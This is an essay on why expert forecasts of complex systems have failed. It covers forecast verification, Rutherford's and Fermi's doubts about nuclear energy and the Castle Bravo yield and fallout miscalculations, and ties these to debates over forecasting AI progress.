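# Why expert forecasts of complex systems have failed, and what that implies for forecasting AI

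## What counts as a failed forecast of a complex system

A forecast is a statement about the future made before anyone can observe the outcome. Governments, firms and doctors act on forecasts every day, and many of these concern systems with many interacting parts, such as economies, epidemics, power grids and the atmosphere. Physicists, engineers, doctors and economists have made confident forecasts about such systems that turned out badly wrong, sometimes because they expected too much and sometimes because they expected too little. Their record matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers, companies and governments now plan around forecasts of what AI will do and when, and many of those forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived.

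Learning from a failed forecast requires knowing that it failed, which is harder than it looks. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that alone does not show that she made a mistake. A forecast may also be too vague to check, or it may be right about whether a machine will work but wrong about how it will affect the world.

### Complex and complicated systems

A complex system has many interacting parts, and the feedbacks among them make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts. A feedback is a loop in which the result of a change strengthens or weakens that change. Scientists have no standard definition of a complex system, as Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. They place complex systems between the mechanical clock, which an observer can predict accurately, and the roll of a die, which nobody can predict.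 In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed the features that scientists usually list and concluded that some are neither necessary nor sufficient and that others are too vague to be useful in analysis. Working researchers still converge on something close to the definition above. In *What is a Complex System, After All?*, which collects their own wordings, several say that the behaviour of the parts does not explain or reveal that of the whole.

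Besides having many parts and feedback, complex systems are non-linear and adaptive, which also makes them hard to forecast. Non-linearity means that effects are out of proportion to causes, so a small difference at the start may lead to a huge difference at the end, and a large one may lead to almost none. Adaptation means that the parts change their behaviour as their circumstances change.

Motorway traffic has all of these properties. Researchers in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to drive at a steady 30 kilometres an hour. The track had no bottleneck, nobody crashed, and inspecting each car would have turned up no fault, yet a jam formed and travelled backwards around the circle. Each driver was only keeping a sensible distance, but whenever one braked slightly, the driver behind braked too. These small corrections would have died away at a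 lower density of cars, but above a certain density they added up to a standstill.

Drivers also adapt. Xu and colleagues describe Braess's paradox, in which a new road built to relieve congestion slows traffic across the whole network because of how drivers choose their routes. A planner who assumed that drivers would keep to their old routes could wrongly forecast that the road would improve traffic.

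A complex system differs from a complicated one. In *Engineering complex systems*, the engineer Ottino (2004) uses an elaborate mechanical watch with about a thousand parts as an example of a complicated system. A watchmaker can understand each part in isolation and reassemble the whole, one key defect may stop the watch, and the watch does not adapt. Ottino's examples of complex systems include ecosystems and the United States power grid. He remarks that engineers may have developed the components of networks like the grid but did not plan how they would connect.

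Whether a system is complicated or complex often depends on where one draws its boundary. A jet engine is complicated, but according to Safety Differently's *Complicated & Complex Systems in Safety Management* (2019), maintaining it is complex because the work involves mechanics, procedures and workplace culture. An expert can therefore know the engine thoroughly and still misjudge how often it will fail in service. Simon Fraser University's *Cake Rocket Child*, which draws on a 2002 paper by Sholom Glouberman and Brenda Zimmerman, makes a similar point about raising a child, where expertise helps but does not ensure the result.

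Some writers go further and argue that an engineering approach cannot work for complex systems at all. In *Emergent Engineering*, Krakauer (2019) lists the assumptions of classical engineering, such as near-faultless components, predictable operating ranges and parts that do not adapt, and argues that complex systems violate nearly every one. He contrasts the Moon landings with the long and disappointing war on cancer. The contrast is suggestive, but he picked the cases to illustrate it, and he also describes successes such as vaccines, which work because they use the immune system's own capacity to adapt.

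It is better to define a complex system by its structure and then find out how well people can forecast it. Xu and colleagues write that complex systems are inherently unpredictable and that nobody would call them complex otherwise. If unpredictability is part of the definition, "forecasts of complex systems fail" is true by definition and readers learn nothing from it. The atmosphere is complex on any definition, and meteorologists forecast it well for some days ahead, although chaos, the rapid growth of tiny errors, limits how far ahead they can forecast.

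### Four kinds of forecast

Asking whether an expert "was right about" a technology combines several questions. The table lists four of them, using invented statements about driverless taxis, set in 2005, as examples.

| Kind of forecast | What the forecaster states | Example | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether something can be done at all | "No computer will ever drive a taxi through city traffic." | One working demonstration |
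| Timing | When something will be done | "Driverless taxis will carry paying passengers by 2015." | The date passes without them |
| Reliability | How often a system will fail | "These taxis will injure someone once in ten million kilometres." | A long record of journeys with a different rate |
| Effect | What a technology or treatment will do to people, markets or society once in use | "Driverless taxis will halve car ownership in cities." | A comparison with what would have happened without them |

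A forecaster can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Someone who said in 2005 that computers would be able to drive taxis, and would do so by 2015, was right about feasibility but too early on timing. The four also differ in how easily they can be checked. A single success refutes a forecast that something cannot be done, but a forecast that it can be done is nearly impossible to disprove if it gives no date. Effect forecasts are the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the technology, and because people may act on the forecast and change the result. For example, if a city warns of queues at a bridge and drivers stay away, the lack of queues does not show that the warning was unreasonable.

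The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group that studies how to check weather forecasts, advises using slightly different methods to check each type of forecast. A yes-or-no forecast of fog, for instance, needs a different test from a forecast of tomorrow's maximum temperature.

Many famous forecasts are too vague to test. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share. The book-summary service Shortform points out that this looks spectacularly wrong, but that Ballmer never said what share would be significant, or in which market. He gave a precise probability, zero, for a vague event. Other forecasters are vague about the probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, says in Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* that people asked to put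 a number on "a distinct possibility" choose anything from about 20% to about 80%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a similar range for "a real possibility", from a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin. A forecaster who uses such a phrase can claim credit if the event happens and escape blame if it does not. A question that anyone can score has a definite event and a deadline. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* includes one such question, whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016.

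### Why one surprise may not show that a forecast was wrong

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong, but events she rates at 10% should happen one time in ten. If they never happened, her probabilities would be too high.

Nate Silver, who builds statistical models of elections, defended his forecast after Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016. His model had given Trump about a 30% chance, and in remarks quoted by Big Think he called it "a highly successful application of modeling" because so many others had said Trump had no chance. The result partly supports that claim, though one election cannot show that 30% was the correct figure. We can compare two forecasts of an event that happened by dividing the probability one gave it by the probability the other gave it. By that measure, the result favours Silver by fifteen to one over a pundit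 who had given Trump 2%, but slightly favours someone who had said 50% over Silver.

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, discuss how hard it is to evaluate the probabilities in presidential forecasts. They warn that, as a result, incentives may shape how much uncertainty forecasters state. More elections would help, but presidential elections take place every four years, so ten results take almost forty years to collect. Forecasts of a new technology can be even harder to evaluate, because the event may happen only once.

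A single surprise can be meaningful evidence against a forecast if the forecaster was very confident. Suppose an engineer expects a machine to fail once in 10,000 runs, and it fails within the first 50. If she is right, the chance of at least one failure that early is about 0.5%. If the true rate is one in 100, the chance is about 39%. The early failure is therefore nearly eighty times as likely under the higher rate, but it doesn't disprove her estimate, as it would have if she had said that failure was impossible.

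### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

One can judge a series of probability forecasts by its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. (Meteorologists call this "reliability", which is unrelated to forecasts of how often a machine breaks down.) Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

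A forecaster can have calibration or discrimination without the other. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because her forecast is the same for wet days and dry ones. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts with the reverse fault. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained in 7% of cases, and when they put it at 80% or more, it rained in 50%. They could tell likelier days from less likely ones, but their high probabilities were far too high. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

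Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed the score that now bears his name. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on that forecast. If the event had happened, she would have scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. A forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

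Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a forecaster says 90% a hundred times and the event happens 90 times, her average score is 0.09, better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If the event happens only 70 times, her average is 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Had she said 70% each time, she would have scored 0.21. Brier complained that the scoring systems of his day encouraged forecasters to hedge or game the system instead of studying the weather, and he wanted a score on which they would do best by stating what they believed. In his words, a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the score by writing down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

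The score for a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Silver's 30% for Trump scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Readers also need to know which version of the score a source uses, because Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice those of the version above.

### Reference class, base rate and surrogate measure

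Any score should be compared with what a simple guess would get, because some things are easy to forecast. In a made-up year of daily rain forecasts from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, the forecaster is right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. But it rains on only 105 days, so somebody who said "no rain" every day would be right 71% of the time.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. For rain tomorrow, the reference class might be every day last year. If it rained on 105 of those 365 days, the base rate is 29%. Using only days at this time of year, or only days that followed a wet day, could give a different base rate. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, so chance affects the base rate more. The Working Group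 describes the same trade-off when it warns that pooling unlike situations can hide differences in forecast performance, and that the separate groups must still contain enough samples. The choice is harder with a new technology, because people may disagree about which past cases resemble it at all. Someone estimating the cost of a new kind of power station could look at earlier power stations, all large construction projects or mass-produced machines, and might get three very different answers.

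A surrogate measure is an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. Exam marks, for example, are a surrogate for what pupils have learned. If teachers have begun to drill for the exam, a forecaster may predict the marks correctly and still be wrong about the learning. Anyone who relies on a surrogate is also forecasting, usually without saying so, that the measure and the outcome will keep moving together. Forecast scores have the same weakness, because, as Brier noted, the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful. The Working Group gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is highly accurate but useful to almost nobody.

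Well-known failures can show how experts go wrong, but not how often, because people remember them for having failed. Suppose the forecaster in the rain example had recorded only her mistakes, the 38 days when she predicted rain that never came and the 23 days when rain surprised her. Someone reading her notes would find 61 errors but couldn't tell that she was wrong on only 17% of days. Anyone who wants the failure rate has to collect forecasts regardless of how they turned out, as studies of how often long-range technology forecasts come true try to do. Hindsight also makes the remembered cases look clearer than they were. Xu and colleagues observe that people can always build a theory to fit a past event, and cite a saying among economists that theories explaining a crisis are everywhere but none can predict one. A convincing account of why an expert went wrong is therefore weak evidence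 that the expert could have known better at the time.

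## Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942: physicists who doubted it could be released

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from atoms "was talking moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago, although in 1939 he too had doubted that one would work. Both men knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, so ignorance of their field does not explain their doubts. Their remarks were narrower than most retellings suggest, though writers often cite them to show that experts cannot foresee new technology, including AI.

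### What Rutherford denied

Rutherford was discussing an accelerator, built by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, that fired protons (positively charged particles) at light elements such as lithium and broke their nuclei apart. According to the text from The Times reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, he granted that one such collision might release far more energy than the proton had brought, but denied that the process could yield energy on average. Nuclei are so small that nearly every proton misses. If, to use invented figures, each hit returned a hundred times the proton's energy and one proton in a million hit, the experimenters would recover one ten-thousandth of the energy they put in. A stronger beam wouldn't help, because the energy used would rise as fast as the energy released. Backreaction compares the scheme to making antimatter for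 fuel at the CERN laboratory and calls Rutherford's judgement perfectly reasonable.

Accounts differ on what Rutherford thought about the future. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he limited his remark to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal". If so, he was describing the situation in 1933, and he was right. The physicist A. S. Eve's 1939 biography reports that he doubted anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value. That is a forecast about feasibility, and most people would now call it wrong, whatever they think of the cost of nuclear power. Newspapers made the claim even broader. Two days after the speech, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

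Other leading physicists, including Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, shared his doubt, according to Invention & Technology. But according to the Evening Post's *Illimitable Power* (1921), the physicist O. W. Richardson had told the same association in 1921 that atomic energy would give an "illimitable supply of power" if anyone could intensify and control it, though he did not say how.

James Chadwick had already announced the neutron, the particle that would make the release of nuclear energy possible, in 1932. That February he told the New York Times, according to a collection of quotations compiled by the physicist Cameron Reed, "I am afraid neutrons will not be of any use to any one." *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the Leicester meeting in the journal Nature, is more confident, describing the neutron as a "very powerful weapon of research" on the same page as the moonshine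 remark, but it does not connect the two.

### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany after Hitler took power, was in London when he read a newspaper account of the speech. He was crossing a street near Russell Square when he thought of a way round Rutherford's objection. A nucleus repels a proton because both are positively charged, but a neutron has no charge and can enter it. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day The Times printed its report of the speech, though Szilard later remembered only that the meeting took place in August, September or October.

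Repeated doubling quickly produces a very large number of neutrons. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller counts about a thousand after ten doublings and a million after twenty. After about eighty, there would be as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

The reaction does not double perfectly in real material, because some neutrons escape and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Its growth depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each splitting that go on to cause another. If k is 0.9, one splitting leads to about ten in all, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the chain dies out. If k is 1.1, the chain grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. This is a feedback, because the reaction produces the neutrons that sustain it, and a small change in k determines whether it dies out or grows explosively.

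Rutherford's reasoning was sound for a process in which experimenters must use energy to produce every projectile. In a chain reaction, the nuclei release the projectiles that cause further reactions. His reasoning left this out, which makes it an example of a missing mechanism, a cause that acts in the real system but is absent from the forecaster's model.

Szilard knew how a chain reaction could work but not which material would sustain one, and he searched for five years without finding it. He first suspected beryllium, partly because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test each of the 92 elements, which the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise. Szilard gave up after experiments on indium led nowhere, and on 21 December 1938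 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent

At almost the same moment, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element of medium weight, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained in February 1939 that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. Hardly anyone had expected it. Reed records that the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that a heavy nucleus might break into large fragments, but this was a conjecture. A physicist could have known all the established physics of 1933 without knowing that a uranium nucleus could split.

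Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and cancelled his withdrawal of the patent. He immediately expected fission to release neutrons, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. The most common form of uranium has 92 protons and 146 neutrons, while typical barium and krypton nuclei together have 92 protons and about 130 neutrons. The fragments therefore start with too many neutrons and might release some. But they can also reduce the surplus by turning neutrons into protons, so he could not tell from this argument how many would be released.

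Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, had thought of the same possibility independently. Szilard wanted physicists to keep it secret, and asked Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi so. By Szilard's later account, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

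Physicists answered part of the question within weeks. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and set up an experiment with Walter Zinn to look for neutrons from uranium. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from the uranium. On 3 March 1939 they detected fast neutrons, about two for each neutron absorbed. Fermi and a group in Paris reached the same result separately.

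That did not settle whether k could exceed 1 in a real pile of uranium. That same month, Fermi told the US Navy that a controlled or an explosive reaction might be possible, but warned that the data might not support accurate predictions, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's official 1945 account. He and Szilard then thought they had shown that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, but a visiting physicist found their mistake. That July, Szilard worked out that graphite would work better than water. According to the official account, nobody could yet tell in the summer of 1940 whether a chain reaction was possible.

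Theory could not settle whether a chain reaction was possible, because the answer depended on how readily particular nuclei absorb neutrons, which has to be measured. Emilio Segrè, who worked on the bomb, said in a remark reprinted by Reed that the whole project would have failed if a few of these figures had differed by a factor of two. Serious doubt was therefore defensible in early 1939. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, is more critical of the doubters. It questions what physical argument could have justified Fermi's "Nuts!" and rejects the defence that the Earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible, since engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. That rebuts the defence, but the necessary measurements were still missing. Szilard's surplus of neutrons was a reason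 to raise Fermi's estimate above ten per cent, though it could not have justified certainty.

### How the war changed the timetable

A bomb also needed a large quantity of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. In 1939 Bohr said that nobody could ever separate enough "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory" (quoted in SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, from a history by Richard Rhodes). He was nearly right about the scale of the effort, but he evidently didn't expect any country to undertake it. The wartime American programme, the Manhattan Project, became what one observer quoted by Reed called "a separate state, with its own airplanes and its own factories". Bohr arrived at its Los Alamos laboratory in December 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark (Wellerstein 2015, *What did Bohr do at Los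 Alamos?*).

For more than a year, the United States put little money into finding out whether a chain reaction was possible. According to SHiPS, President Roosevelt's uranium committee provided $6,000 for graphite, and its chairman, Lyman Briggs, felt no urgency. Szilard recalled that nobody in the country ran a single experiment on setting up a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940. Officials worried that Congress would investigate them if they spent half a million dollars and the idea failed. In November 1940, Columbia received a contract for $40,000.

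Both the forecasts and the spending then changed. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, wrote that a bomb made with uranium-235 would be "practically irresistible". Chadwick, who had seen no use for neutrons nine years earlier, concluded in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and began taking sleeping pills. That November the physicist Arthur Compton told the American government that a bomb seemed as sure as any untried prediction could be. In March 1942 Roosevelt ordered the work to go ahead with "due regard to time", and on 2 December Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction.

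Between 1940 and 1942, researchers made better measurements and governments at war decided to pay for the work. Anyone who had assumed that work would continue at the pace of early 1940 would have predicted a date for the first reactor that was much too late. Predicting when a new technology will arrive partly means predicting how badly people will want it, and physicists are no better placed to judge that than anyone else.

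### What the anecdotes can prove

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), uses the nuclear story to argue that experts can think an invention is decades away shortly before it arrives. Yudkowsky pairs Fermi with Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off and flew two years later. He argues that when experts say an invention is fifty years away, they are often reporting that they don't see how to do it, and they would feel the same if it were two years away. He suggests that Rutherford made a related mistake by judging the future by how hard it was to split atoms with the tools of 1933. The philosopher Toby Ord cites the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, as reasons to distrust leading authorities when they confidently dismiss a technology.

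In 2020 the researcher Michael Aird agreed with much of what both men conclude, but replied that the cases support their conclusions less clearly than the two men imply. He noted that the only evidence for Wright's remark is Wright's own recollection in 1908, and that a successful inventor may misremember or embellish an earlier moment of despair. Even if Wright did say it, he said it privately, and perhaps only once. Yudkowsky also reports that Fermi, in about 1940, put net power from fission fifty years away, but he admits that he has lost the source, so that figure should carry little weight.

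Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played this down because he dreaded the weapon it would make possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes his fear that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not an honest forecast and cannot show how well experts predict. But Rutherford could have feared the weapon and also thought it unlikely, and the poor yield of proton beams explains his remark without any hidden motive. A weaker form of Aird's point still holds, which is that a public statement by an expert with a reason to calm people is poor evidence of what the expert believes.

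Fermi may have been well calibrated when he said ten per cent, and this may have been the one time in ten. If we compare forecasts by the ratio used earlier for elections, someone who had said 50% gave the outcome five times the probability Fermi did, and someone who had said 1% gave it a tenth of Fermi's. Only a longer list of his forecasts, which nobody in the exchange had, could show whether he was usually too doubtful.

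One reader objected that an expert who believes 10% and says "remote" misleads the listener almost as badly as an expert who has the probability wrong. Aird largely agreed, but noted that the two problems need different remedies. Listeners can clear up vague wording by asking for a number, as Rabi did, but if the estimate itself is wrong, a number may only make the error look precise. The Columbia conversation supports asking, because "Nuts!" gave Szilard and Rabi nothing to act on, whereas "ten per cent" let them weigh the chance against what was at stake. Szilard and Fermi also disagreed about what caution required. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

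The same reader also argued that Fermi's exact figure hardly matters. Whether he said 10% or 0.001%, he lacked most of the information he needed, so the case shows how hard such forecasts are. That is true, but it doesn't mean that experts are overconfident, because a forecaster who lacks information can give a middling probability without making a mistake.

### A forecast that provokes its own refutation

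In his main text, Ord writes that Szilard conceived the chain reaction "the very next morning" after Rutherford's dismissal. Aird pointed out that the timing was no coincidence, because the dismissal prompted the idea, and he thought this made Rutherford's error less surprising. One critic drew the opposite lesson, that people should trust experts' dismissals even less if those dismissals spur others to prove them wrong. Yudkowsky describes the same effect among AI researchers. At a conference, he asked a panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. They hesitated, and he jokes that they knew Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the room and might have his company do it.

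Aird doubted that forecasts backfire like this in general, and the nuclear case supports him. Rutherford's remark gave Szilard the idea of a chain reaction, but Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without any help from Szilard's search, and Fermi and the Paris group then independently thought of looking for neutrons. Without the remark, someone would probably still have produced a chain reaction, perhaps somewhat later. The Frisch–Peierls forecast had a stronger effect, but it helped bring about what it predicted, because governments that believed a bomb was possible spent the money needed to build one.

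Aird's broadest objection was to the choice of cases. People looking for experts who were badly wrong could find four striking examples whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding them is little evidence either way. That Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all used the same few examples may even suggest that such examples are rare. One reader replied that a first data point can teach a great deal, as weighing a single sweet does to someone with no idea how heavy sweets are. But that argument assumes a random sample, and people did not pick Rutherford at random. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had a better answer. If only about a hundred technologies have mattered as much as flight and nuclear weapons, and both of those surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies have done so, however selectively people chose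 the examples. He also proposed a fairer test, in which someone would take a list of inventions that broke sharply with earlier trends, chosen without regard to what experts had said about them, and count how many had surprised the experts of the day.

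## The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954: a yield outside the predicted range

Twenty years after Rutherford's speech, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory had to forecast how much energy a new kind of hydrogen bomb would release. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the device, code-named Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Histories usually report that its designers expected about 6 megatons, the energy of six million tons of TNT, but it released 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout then came down on inhabited islands that should have been safe according to a second forecast.

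### Whether 15 megatons lay outside the stated range

The 15-megaton yield shows that the designers were wrong only if their predicted range excluded it, and accounts of that range disagree. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives 6 megatons as the expected yield in *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014), but as the maximum in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013). Joint Task Force Seven, which ran the test, recorded a different range. In its memorandum *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), written six weeks after the test, commander Percy Clarkson and scientific director Alvin Graves put the most probable yield at 3 to 5 megatons and the upper limit at about 8, roughly half the actual yield.

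Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, an official history for the US Department of Defense, reply that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". They write that Los Alamos radioed an upper limit to the task force on 18 February, and that the designers thought the yield could be as large as it was. They omit the figure but quote its description as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". A declassified Los Alamos telegram gives one device a best estimate of 6.5 megatons and a high value of 12, which it describes in almost exactly those words. Censors blacked out the device names, so it is not certain that the entry refers to Bravo, but the matching words make it likely. If it does, Bravo's yield was a quarter above the upper limit set for safety.

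William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had allowed for a larger yield than predicted. Kunkle and Ristvet report that in December 1953 he ordered safety distances to be based on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. According to a memorandum by an air force officer (Crosby, 1954), planners positioned most of the aircraft for a 20-megaton explosion and two for a 12-megaton one. Ogle's caution may have saved the crews' lives.

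### A cause missing from the calculation

Bravo's fuel was a solid compound containing two isotopes of lithium, forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), and the rest was lithium-7. The designers treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but it also reacted in the explosion and greatly increased the yield.

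This is the clearest example of a missing mechanism. The designers' work on the reactions they included may have been excellent, but more work on those reactions would not have revealed the one they left out. Suppose someone forecasts a household's electricity bill by measuring every appliance she knows about, and arrives at £100, give or take £5. If she has missed an electric water heater, the bill may be £200. Her £5 margin covers only her uncertainty about the appliances on her list, and measuring them again would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. Leaving out something that uses electricity can only make her estimate too low, just as leaving out a source of energy made the designers' forecast too low.

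They had checked their methods against experience. The only earlier American test on this scale was Mike, in 1952, which yielded about 10.5 megatons. The Los Alamos telegram appears to show that their calculations gave only 6.5 megatons for Mike and 4.5 for the new device. Scaling up the new device's figure in proportion to the error for Mike gives about 7, and after a closer comparison they settled on 6.5. The correction was sensible, but Mike had burned liquid hydrogen rather than a lithium compound, so they could learn nothing about lithium-7 from its result. Comparing a model with past cases can correct only for causes that affected those cases.

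### The forecast of where the fallout would go

The task force forecast the fallout by treating the cloud as a column about 15 miles wide and working out how the wind at each height would carry its particles as they fell. Its officers had little experience of such large explosions, so they added margins. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of the 6 that past tests suggested, allowed it to spread more widely, and included smaller particles than usual, which doubled the area at risk.

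All three margins applied to terms already in the model, which did not include dangerous fallout from the top of the cloud. Planners expected the head of the cloud to rise into the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet over the tropics. Particles falling from there at the usual 5,000 feet an hour would take at least 12 hours to reach the ground, and by then they would have scattered and lost much of their radioactivity. But the explosion threw up millions of tons of pulverized coral, and some of the grains were far larger than the forecasters had assumed and fell quickly. Ten minutes after the explosion the head of the cloud was 75 miles across and still growing. Fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours.

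The 82 people of Rongelap received far more radiation than the 154 people of Utirik, 270 nautical miles from Bikini. Seventeen of the Rongelap people were away fishing at the nearby atoll of Ailinginae. The task force estimated doses of 100 to 130 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) at Rongelap and 17 roentgens at Utirik. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) quotes testimony from Jeton Anjain, a Marshallese minister, that children played in the powdery white fallout and ate it. In 2010, experts at the US National Cancer Institute projected that fallout might account for 55% of all cancers among the people exposed on Rongelap.

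Belief in the forecast also slowed the rescue. On the afternoon of the test, radiation at a weather station on Rongerik, the next atoll to the east, exceeded the 100 milliroentgens an hour that an instrument there could measure. Joint Task Force Seven recorded that nobody "viewed with concern" this reading, which ships at sea were also exceeding. The next morning a monitor measured 2,000. The Navy evacuated Rongelap on 3 March and Utirik on 4 March. It left 401 people on another atoll, Ailuk, because it expected their total dose to stay below 20 roentgens.

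A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, was about 80 miles east of the explosion with a crew of 23. The task force had closed an area of roughly 335 by 150 miles to shipping. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that the closure was mainly meant to keep foreign observers away, though many writers have taken the area for the zone of expected fallout. To protect ships from fallout, aircraft searched along the cloud's expected path. On the two days before the test they searched to the north-west, following earlier wind forecasts. By the time the forecast shifted to the east-north-east, only the search on the day of the test remained, and it did not protect the boat from fallout. One of the crew died some months later. Brookings attributes his death to radiation, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the cause is still disputed.

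### How much the yield, the wind and the planners each contributed

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press on 31 March that the wind had shifted, and Wellerstein repeats this. The task force's weather officers protested that the explanation was unfair to them. In their memorandum, Clarkson and Graves called the wind forecast "essentially correct" and put its error at about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, within the normal range. At Rongelap's distance, such an error would move the centre of the fallout by about 20 miles.

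Other critics, including Jonathan Weisgall and the historian Stewart Firth, accuse the commanders of firing despite knowing that winds were blowing towards Rongelap. Records of the briefings partly support them. On the morning before the test, the radiation safety officer described the outlook for the inhabited atolls as "very favorable". By evening, conditions were worsening, and at midnight the most pessimistic forecast had low-level winds blowing towards Rongelap. The officers judged these winds too slow to matter, since fallout would need 12 to 15 hours to reach the atoll. Kunkle and Ristvet argue convincingly that the low winds were not to blame, because debris at that height soon dropped into the trade winds, which carried it back to Bikini. The fallout on Rongelap came from the top of the cloud.

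The size of the cloud explains the fallout on Rongelap better than the wind does. The forecast line of heaviest fallout passed 45 miles from the atoll. A column 15 miles wide, centred on that line, would have missed Rongelap by more than 35 miles. Clarkson and Graves later estimated that the real source was about 100 miles across, which would extend 50 miles to either side of the line and cover the atoll.

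Historians disagree about how far the unexpected yield was responsible for the disaster. Most popular accounts treat it as a main cause. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the planned yield, and point to Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, whose cloud rose nearly as high as Bravo's. They are probably right that some fallout would have arrived, but they understate the difference in scale. After ten minutes Union's cloud was 45 miles across and covered little more than a third of the area of Bravo's. The inhabited islands also lie at the extreme edge of the fallout in the reconstruction they consider best, and a smaller cloud would have made the most difference there.

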